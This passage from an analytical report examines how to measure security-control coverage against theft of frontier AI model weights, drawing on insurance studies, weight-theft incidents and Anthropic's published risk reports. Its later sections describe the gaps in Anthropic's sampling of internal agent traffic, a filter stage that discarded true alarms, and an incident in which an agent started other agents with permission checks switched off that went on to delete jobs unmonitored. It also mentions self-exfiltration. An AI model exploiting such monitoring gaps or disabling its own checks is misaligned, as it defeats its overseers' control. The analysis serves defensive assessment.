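The team then compared companies that said they had fully implemented the guidance with those that had implemented it partly or not at all. The full implementers had 15.8 controls on average, against 14.7 for the rest, and 42 per cent of them reported an incident, against 49 per cent. If the extra controls caused the whole difference, the effect of one control would be:

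**(42% − 49%) ÷ (15.8 − 14.7) ≈ −6.4 percentage points**

This is an instrumental variable method, which needs something that changes the number of controls but affects incidents in no other way. With the earlier adjustments, each extra control reduced the chance of an incident by an estimated 4.7 percentage points. For the companies most at risk, having 18 controls instead of 13 would reduce the chance of an incident from 81 to 58 per cent. Having all six of the most basic controls, such as two-factor login and prompt updates, would reduce it from 80 to 42 per cent.

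These effects are large but very uncertain. The 95 per cent range runs from about 10 points fewer incidents to 1 point more for a single control, and from 81 points fewer to 5 points more for the six basic controls.

The method also depends on the debatable assumption that vigilance reduces incidents only by leading companies to adopt more controls. Gandal and colleagues, who treat full implementation as a sign of vigilance, think this is reasonable. But a vigilant company probably also applies its controls more widely and reads its alerts. Among companies that had all six basic controls, 47 per cent of the full implementers had an incident, compared with 65 per cent of the others. Gandal and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, since the others may have added the controls after an attack. It could equally mean that some companies use the same six controls better than others, in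 which case the method overstates the effect of the number of controls.

They also note that some companies may have implemented the guidance because of an attack, which would make controls look less effective than they are. The outcome is also a poor measure of loss, because it includes failed attempts and only about a tenth of the companies with an incident reported any harm.

### What insurance claims add

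Insurers see events serious enough for a customer to report. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 report from the insurance broker and consultancy, matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of American claims, from November 2020 to November 2021. The outcome was a claim or a formal notice that one might follow. For each control, Marsh McLennan calculated:

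**signal strength = chance of an event without the control ÷ chance of an event with it**

A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control had events twice as often.

| Control | Companies that have it | Signal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings ("hardening") | 96% | 5.58 |
| Managing administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 |
| Patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 |
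| Phishing drills at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 |
| Patching critical flaws within seven days | 53% | 1.57 |

Hardening has by far the highest ratio, but only 4 per cent of companies lacked it. In a sample of 1,000, that would be 40 companies, and they may well have been badly run in other ways. If 5 per cent of the other 960 had an event, that would be 48 events, compared with about 11 among the 40 without hardening, so most victims would have had the control.

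In the two patching rows, quickly patching critical flaws oddly has a lower ratio than quickly patching high-severity ones, which are less dangerous. A likely explanation is that companies that hurry even with the less dangerous flaws are unusually diligent about everything. The questionnaire also asked for a company's target time, not how long patching actually took.

Marsh McLennan tested each control without accounting for what else the company had in place. This can inflate every ratio in the table, because companies that have a given control may also be more diligent in other ways. In its press release, Marsh McLennan still claimed a "direct link" between controls and reduced risk, and Marsh McLennan (2023) told organisations that they could now spend their money on the controls that protect best.

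According to Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), companies that rehearse their response to a breach are 13 per cent less likely to have a material cyber event. A practised team might stop a small intrusion from becoming a material one. But rehearsals don't keep intruders out, so part of the difference probably comes from other ways in which companies that rehearse differ from those that don't.

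#### The same control, applied widely or narrowly

The results for multifactor login bear most directly on how to score coverage. Marsh McLennan asked companies whether they required it for each of three uses. The ratio was 1.25 for remote access, 0.85 for administrators' accounts and 0.84 for the most sensitive data. Taken literally, the last two ratios mean that companies with the control had more events than companies without it. Companies that required it for all three uses had a higher ratio, 1.44.

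*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies from universities, insurers and security companies. One, from Microsoft, found that multifactor login cut the risk of compromise for individual accounts by 99 per cent. Woods and Seymour suggest that an organisation gets less protection than this if it adopts the control unevenly. They conclude that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has one. A coverage figure built from yes-or-no answers doesn't show how controls are implemented.

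Their review also contains a likely example of confounding. In data on ransomware victims, 69 per cent of those with multifactor login paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without. Multifactor login doesn't help victims restore their files, so the difference probably reflects better overall security among those who had it.

The 2021 review concluded that current evidence couldn't show which security measures reduce harm. Woods and Seymour later used insurers' data to rank the measures, putting reducing the number of exposed systems first and fast patching second. They state that they both worked for the cyber insurer Coalition, whose data their review uses. Coalition found, for example, that customers running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.

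#### Can an overall score predict claims?

The best evidence for a single score comes from BitSight, a company that rates organisations by scanning their internet-facing systems. Woods and Seymour report that in a BitSight and Marsh study of insurance claims from 2018 to 2021, BitSight's overall rating predicted claims better than any other variable, with patching speed second. BitSight sells these ratings, so it had an interest in the result. Its scans observe the state of a company's systems, which a questionnaire can't, but they miss everything inside the network.

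A test of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic controls, measured something closer to catalogue coverage. Researchers picked 200 known software flaws at random and found that 137 could affect at least one of four imaginary companies. The controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5 per cent of those 137. Woods and Seymour expect the scheme to stop a much smaller share of real attacks, because the test assumed prompt patching and attackers don't choose flaws at random. Attackers only ever use about 5 per cent of known flaws.

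An organisation's size can matter more than its controls. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and websites a company managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in network abuse between companies. Adding tens of security indicators explained another 3 per cent. A large company with excellent coverage may therefore have more incidents than a small one with poor coverage, because it has more to attack.

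### Too few developers and the wrong attackers

Nobody could repeat these studies on frontier developers. Gandal and colleagues had 993 companies and still couldn't firmly rule out that controls had no effect. Suppose there are ten frontier developers, five with strong controls and a 2 per cent yearly chance of losing their weights, and five with weak controls and a 10 per cent chance. The chance that none of them suffers a theft in a given year is:

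**0.98⁵ × 0.90⁵ ≈ 53%**

In this example, weak controls make a theft five times as likely. But even if every theft became public, there would be no thefts to compare in more than half of all years.

RAND's OC4 and OC5 attackers are also probably almost absent from insurance data. A ransomware gang has to contact its victim to get paid, and an insured victim will usually then make a claim. A state that copies a model for its own use has good reason to stay hidden, and a victim can't claim for a theft it hasn't noticed. Controls that work against criminals may work less well against state attackers. In a study of Google accounts that Woods and Seymour cite, a login check on the user's device stopped 94 per cent of phishing attacks but only 76 per cent of targeted ones.

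The warnings about measurement apply better to frontier AI developers than the effect sizes do. A developer that requires two-person approval for its main store of weights but not for its backups gets the same tick on a checklist as one that requires it everywhere. The same problem arises with companies that use multifactor login on only some of their systems.

### Known thefts of model weights

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft for any kind of AI model as of December 2025. That finding now needs narrowing, because Google's threat researchers observed several extortion operations in the second quarter of 2026 in which attackers stole proprietary AI data, including models, and threatened to publish it (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors*, 2026). The victims were technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media organisations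 in North America and Europe, and the magazine names no frontier developer among them.

Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it detected misuse of its internal credentials and at first found no evidence that anyone had accessed models or training data, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). On 24 October attackers got in again through an outside cloud provider. In November Fireworks disclosed that someone had accessed incomplete model weights belonging to some customers, according to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026).

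Reports differ on which break-in at Fireworks AI exposed the weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) links the exposure to the first break-in, while the Russian business magazine Инк links it to the second. If UNN is right, the company's first investigation missed access that a later one found. Access to the weights doesn't mean they were copied, and an incomplete set may be of little use to a thief.

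Outsiders have also been able to access private models without, as far as anyone knows, doing any harm. In 2024, researchers from the security company Wiz showed that they could access customers' models on three hosting services, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). A year later, Wiz found that an AI company had accidentally published access tokens for about a thousand private models, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* (2025).

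None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's complete weights, and no such theft appears to have become public by early December 2026.

### Why the lack of known thefts says little

Copying model weights leaves the original in place, and the model keeps serving customers as before. The developer will learn of the theft only if its monitoring caught the copying, the thief makes contact, or the model turns up somewhere else. Even then, the public will learn of it only if someone discloses it.

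How much reassurance to take from the silence depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Let q be the chance of a theft before considering the silence, and d the chance that a theft would have become public by now. Then:

**chance of a theft, given that none is known = q(1 − d) ÷ (1 − qd)**

Suppose q is 20 per cent.

| Chance that a theft would become public (d) | Chance that one has happened anyway |
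|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |

The first row might describe an extortion gang, which threatens to publish what it stole. The last row is closer to a state intelligence service, whose top operations rarely become public, according to RAND's experts. The lack of known thefts is therefore fairly good evidence that no gang has tried to ransom a frontier model, but very weak evidence that no state has secretly copied one.

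Ranking developers by their known thefts would also be unfair. A developer that records every transfer from its weight servers has a reasonable chance of discovering a theft and having to admit it, while one without such records could lose the same weights and truthfully say that it has no evidence of a theft.

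## What do AI developers and security standards measure today?

Outsiders can tell little about a developer's security from the lack of known thefts, so they have to rely on what developers publish. Developers mostly publish which attackers they aim to stop and what kinds of controls they use. No leading developer appears to publish a figure for how completely its controls cover the threats. Anthropic has published the fullest account of its security.

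### Anthropic's 2025 account of its protections

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that its policy required for models above certain levels of danger. Anthropic hadn't established that the model needed them, but couldn't rule it out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the attackers the company considered, the asset it was protecting (model weights) and the ways an attacker might reach them.

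Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect weights against "most attackers", including activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and state campaigns that don't single out the company. It doesn't cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

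The attackers in scope roughly match RAND's OC3 class without its more dangerous insiders. An assessor therefore couldn't use RAND's list of 29 attack vectors feasible for OC3 without changing it. They would need to split bribery, for example, into bribing employees who can access the weights and bribing employees who can't.

Anthropic groups the attacks into six vectors. The table pairs each with measures from the same document. Anthropic itself makes the pairings for employee devices, the supply chain and data removal. The other three follow from its descriptions of the measures.

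| Attack vector | Anthropic's examples | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Employee devices | Malware, phishing, stolen laptops | Only approved software can run |
| Supply chain | Compromised software libraries, development tools or cloud providers | Extra code reviews, signed changes, scans of outside code |
| Physical attacks | Stealing devices from offices, planting surveillance equipment, coercing staff | Layered office security, guest management |
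| Cloud systems | Exposed servers, wrong settings | Configuration standards, restricted storage locations |
| Widening limited access | A user with some access reaching the weights | Minimal permissions, a second person's approval |
| Removing data | Sending it over the network or through outside services | Limits on outgoing data |

If an assessor counted a vector as covered whenever Anthropic described at least one measure against it, coverage would be six out of six. Almost any competent company would get the same score because the vectors are defined so broadly. Splitting physical attacks into Anthropic's three examples makes coverage harder to judge. Guest management may stop a thief from entering an office, but it does not protect an employee who is threatened at home. The two-person rule helps in that case, unless the attacker can also coerce or deceive the second person.

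The six vectors also leave out two entries on RAND's list, model extraction and distillation. Anthropic does defend against distillation but discusses it separately, so an assessor who used only the six vectors would miss what Anthropic says about the weakness of those defences. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to make a model noticeably better at high-risk tasks. It also reports that Anthropic describes its defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

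#### What "more than 100 controls" means

The 2025 document describes its main measures as part of a set of more than 100 new controls. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic mentioned more than 100 different controls but did not say they were all new. Neither count measures coverage, because different controls often address the same attacks, as Rahman and Williams's data showed.

Anthropic's long table of security measures maps them to the requirements of the ASL-3 standard rather than to attacks. It shows, for instance, that 5.2 per cent of employees worked in security or related roles, which met the requirement of roughly 5 to 10 per cent. This is useful evidence of effort, but a company could employ the same share of security staff and still leave its backups unprotected.

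The policy behind the standard came closer to requiring a coverage table. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for threat modelling that followed good practice, "such as use of the MITRE ATT&CK Framework", to connect threats, assets and attack vectors. ATT&CK was an example, so Anthropic could have used something else and still complied. If it mapped its controls to ATT&CK, it hasn't published the result.

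The same policy called for independent checks of the threat model, an audit of whether a sample of the controls worked in practice, and regular attacks by expert red teams. These would provide much of the evidence needed for a coverage mark. Anthropic reported that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to its early design, and that it held several security certifications. It did not report results from testing whether the controls worked, such as how many attacks the red teams tried or how many succeeded.

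Anthropic was fairly open about weak points. It called its limits on outgoing data preliminary, and said that its software restrictions and device monitoring together blocked "less sophisticated malware". It also planned to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls, and to improve the metrics it used to make sure staff resolved them promptly, so it was already measuring something close to what an assessor would want. The number of open exceptions for each control would be more informative than the number of controls, because a single exception can leave one copy of the weights exposed.

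### The dispute over cloud providers

Anthropic runs its models partly in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In November 2025, Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this put the company in breach of its own policy. The argument has four steps:

1. The policy promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams.
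2. Anthropic sends copies of the weights to many ordinary data centres owned by other large technology companies.
3. If a senior executive at one of those companies approved a theft, its team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

Habryka didn't think such a theft was likely, and guessed in a comment that there was about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. Habryka didn't regard Anthropic's choice as especially reckless, but objected that the company's actual security didn't cover an attack that its written promise did.

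Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions for the named providers. Clinton couldn't discuss particular partnerships. By Habryka's account, Clinton added that a change to the policy on 14 May 2025 dealt with the concern. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the change extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, defined as those with access to systems that process the weights.

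The disagreement then shifted to who counts as an "insider". Habryka took the word to mean Anthropic's employees and perhaps its contractors, so a Google executive would be an outside attacker and in scope. Another Anthropic employee understood it to include people at partner companies with authorised access, and cited a US government definition of insider threats that seemed to support this. Habryka estimated that Anthropic's reading could exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from scope, compared with 50 to 100 on the narrower reading. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and later clarified that partner staff who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access were still in scope. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them.

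Both sides had reasonable points about the text. The standard listed "internal employees" among the attackers, which supports the narrow reading. But Anthropic's 2025 document also requires partners to have their own insider protections, so the company had clearly considered the partners' staff. Without access to the contracts and the data centres, outsiders can't tell whether the protections would have worked.

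The choice of definition can affect measured coverage more than any control does. Programme A in the earlier example has no control on insiders, the server management network or physical removal. If its developer declares insiders out of scope, its coverage rises from 70 per cent (seven of ten techniques) to 78 per cent (seven of nine). The effect on the attack paths is much larger. Insiders were the only way in without a control, so every remaining path has at least one control on it. The system now appears closed, although its security has not changed.

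A developer could avoid arguing over the word by grouping people according to what they can access and marking each group as in or out of scope. The groups would be its own staff with access to the weights, its staff without access, technicians at cloud providers, those providers' executives, and administrators at customers' sites. Where a group's inclusion is disputed, an assessor could then calculate coverage with and without it.

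### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four times by July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still uses "ASL-3" for the protections on existing models, and Anthropic promises to maintain or improve those protections. For more capable models, the policy no longer lists required controls, an approach Anthropic found "overly rigid". Under the policy, a developer should instead make a strong argument that particular groups of attackers won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, including by stealing weights. The policy no longer includes the ASL-3 criteria, which referred to ATT&CK.

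There is a good case for this change. Gandal and colleagues' survey and the insurance data suggest that having a control matters less than how a company uses it, and that a fixed list can reward the wrong work. With an argument, a developer can also explain why several weak controls are enough together, or why one strong control isn't. However, two developers can easily disagree about what makes an argument strong, as Anthropic acknowledges. The argument could include a coverage table, so that the developer would at least have to name each attack and say what stops it.

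The 2026 policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 once AI can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate most AI research. It doesn't commit to reaching that level alone, because a careful company that stopped to improve its security could fall behind less careful ones. It does plan to pursue ambitious security research projects and keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, which AI would search for signs of attack.

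RAND lists 37 attack vectors as feasible for an OC4 attacker and 29 as feasible for an OC3 attacker. A developer that covered only those 29 would score 100 per cent against its current target, OC3, and 78 per cent against the recommended target, OC4.

#### A different reason for the same exclusion

The policy now requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. In the report for February 2026, Anthropic kept the six attack vectors and described ten notable controls:

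- limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems
- a second employee's approval for access to weights
- a list of approved software for staff devices
- physical security keys for logging in
- a list of approved devices
- restrictions on where cloud systems can store weights
- hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts
- separation between networks of different sensitivity
- central monitoring
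- rejection of sensitive operations that come from unapproved networks.

Sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days remained out of scope, but Anthropic's explanation had changed. In 2025, it excluded the most capable outside attackers on the ground that tests should confirm that its model wouldn't add much to their ability to do harm. It excluded the insiders mainly because they were few, and because a criminal was more likely to misuse the model by getting round its safeguards than by stealing it. In February 2026, it wrote that stopping such attackers would take more investment in security than it had made. A coverage figure limited to attackers in scope would be the same whether protection against the others was unnecessary or missing, so a developer should publish its reasons for each exclusion beside the figure.

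The August 2026 report kept the same scope and the same ten controls, according to ai.rud.is. In the report, Anthropic stated that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop the excluded attackers. It also expected the problem to get harder, because new data centres add places to attack and some cloud providers have less mature security than others. Stronger safeguards on ordinary use could also make theft more attractive by comparison, because a thief who has the weights doesn't face those safeguards.

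Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but removed them from the public version without identifying which six. An outside assessor could therefore give full credit to at most four controls, without knowing which four. The secrecy is understandable, and Anthropic's policy allows for private checks. Outside reviewers must see an almost complete version of a report if it covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and its redactions would prevent outsiders from judging its conclusions. Below that threshold, the review is voluntary unless the trust that helps oversee the company requests one.

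### Percentages that come closer to coverage

The risk reports include some percentages, but these are for the monitoring of Anthropic's own AI agents. They are relevant to weight theft because Anthropic counts a model copying itself out of the company among the dangers it considers.

In February 2026, a monitoring model checked at least 10 per cent of the code edits and commands that Claude carried out for more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic tested the monitor on records of simulated misbehaviour. It caught 91 per cent of 187 subtle attacks, all 37 simple attacks from a British government test, 98 per cent of 46 other attacks, and all five real records that staff had altered to include an attack.

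Two of these results are perfect, but the smaller one establishes little. By the formula for successful tests, 37 successes out of 37 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8 per cent. Five out of five are compatible with a rate of up to 45 per cent, even if the five records were a random sample of real attacks, which they weren't. Anthropic reported the number of trials, which makes this calculation possible. Trial counts would also be useful for tests of controls on weights.

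By August, Anthropic was running two monitors and publishing how much of each kind of traffic they checked. ai.rud.is gives these rates.

| Internal AI traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Replies with written-out reasoning, from the most common agent software | 100% |
| Other replies with reasoning and signs that the model used tools | 5% |
| Actions with a possible impact, from the most common coding agents | 25% |
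| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently |

A single average would hide the most important differences. Suppose an agent copies a file of weights in one exchange that belongs in the fourth row. A monitor has a one in 500 chance of reviewing that exchange. If the agent needs 1,000 such exchanges and the system samples them independently, the chance of reviewing at least one is 86 per cent. Sampling therefore gives reasonable protection against a long campaign but almost none against a theft completed in one exchange.

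Monitoring can also fail to catch problems in the activity it covers. A second stage of software removes false alarms before people review about 50 cases a week. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary by thezvi, notes that this stage reduced false alarms about 185-fold but in two cases also discarded most of the true alarms. A staff member from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. Anthropic also acknowledged simple ways to disable the monitoring but withheld the details.

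These percentages leave out some agent activity, as an incident at Anthropic shows. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent followed outdated instructions and started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Neither the employee's AI use nor the new agents were monitored, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this. If an agent had copied a file instead, there would have been no missing jobs to alert the company.

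An assessor working from a list of controls would have marked "misuse of AI agents" as covered, since Anthropic had a monitoring system and had tested it. However, the system did not run everywhere it was needed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

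A control can also stop working without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic handled traffic from its human-feedback contractors without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. A list of installed controls would have looked complete throughout those 11 months. These filters don't protect weights, but the same fault could affect an alarm on a weight server.

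### Other companies and the European code

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published similar frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required stronger security for models that reached a "High" level of dangerous capability, and described that security by areas of practice, such as threat modelling, access management and independent audits. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended a security level for each dangerous capability and related these levels to RAND's.

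These commitments are hard to compare because Anthropic names attackers, OpenAI named security practices, and Google DeepMind named security levels. None of the documents gives a coverage figure, and a company could satisfy any of the three descriptions with low or high coverage, depending on how thoroughly it applied its controls.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can choose to sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires more of the information an assessor would need. Signatories must set a "security goal" that names the attackers they intend to stop, including outside groups and insiders. For models with systemic risk whose weights they haven't released, they must also keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights. That register is the first step in building a catalogue for a particular developer,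 but the code doesn't require the remaining steps.

### Thresholds, overlays and standards

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by the French non-profit SaferAI, proposes a way to make such commitments easier to check. It pairs a threshold for how dangerous a model is with a threshold for how good the protections are. The first is set on a "key risk indicator", such as the model's score on a test of hacking ability, and the second on a "key control indicator". If a model crosses the first threshold, the developer must show that the protections meet the second before continuing.

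A RAND security level could serve as the second threshold, but a number would be easier to test. For example, a developer might promise that no more than 10 GB a day can leave its weight servers unnoticed. A coverage figure could also be a threshold, such as "at least 90 per cent of the catalogue, with at least two controls on every path", though the requirement for two controls on every path matters more than the percentage.

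In December 2025, SaferAI published scores for 12 companies' frameworks, based on 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices already in these frameworks would have scored 52 per cent. Almost none of the companies had defined in numbers how much risk they would accept, which makes it difficult to say how good their protections need to be.

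These percentage scores are based on companies' written policies, not their security. A company would score badly if its policy were vague, even if its protection were excellent, and could score well with a precise policy that it ignored. The scores are most useful for showing whether outsiders could tell if a company had broken its promises.

Standards bodies mostly produce lists of controls. NIST has proposed "control overlays" for AI, which select controls from its SP 800-53 catalogue and adapt them to particular uses, including the work of AI developers. An overlay saves a company from sorting through hundreds of general controls. However, the share of an overlay that a company has implemented would measure only compliance. To measure coverage, an assessor would also need to map each control to the attacks on weights that it addresses.

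The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is more specific about weights. An assessor can directly measure the results of some of its controls, such as the physical cap on outgoing data. Other controls depend on how their parts fit together. For example, an assessor who confirms that two encryption devices come from different suppliers must also check that the suppliers don't both use the same vulnerable chip. A developer that reported the share of SL5 controls it had installed would count the cap and a minor administrative rule equally.

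Standards describe the defences a company should have, while audits and red-teaming can show whether those defences work. *AI Security Priorities* calls for audit protocols and red-teaming specifications. If every developer used the same specifications, an outsider could compare two companies' results without seeing the details of either one's defences.

### An intrusion through outside software

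In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with its models. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

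The intrusion might not have changed a coverage figure for model weights. If the business systems have no connection to the weights, the intrusion is outside the scope of the figure. If they do, the agents had completed the first stage of an attack path but had not yet got past the later controls. Internal messages could also help an attacker impersonate a colleague or work out who approves access to the weights. Nobody outside the company can tell from the two accounts how close the agents came to the weights.

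If Anthropic had published a coverage figure before the intrusion, it would probably have counted this kind of attack as covered, because its 2025 document places outside software under the supply chain vector and describes several measures against that vector. If it had covered 30 of the 40 entries in a catalogue, withdrawing credit for this one would have lowered its coverage from 75 to 72.5 per cent, a fall few readers would notice.

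Before the intrusion, the entry might have read "outside software: covered, measures in place". Afterwards, it should read "outside software: failed one test on business systems; not tested on weight systems". An assessor would then know to ask whether the same supplier, or the same kind of login, also protects anything closer to the weights. In April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data suppliers used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to unreleased models. ai.rud.is reports that the key worked for about two weeks and that Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could use the models but not copy the weights, so a catalogue limited to weight theft would also have left out this incident.
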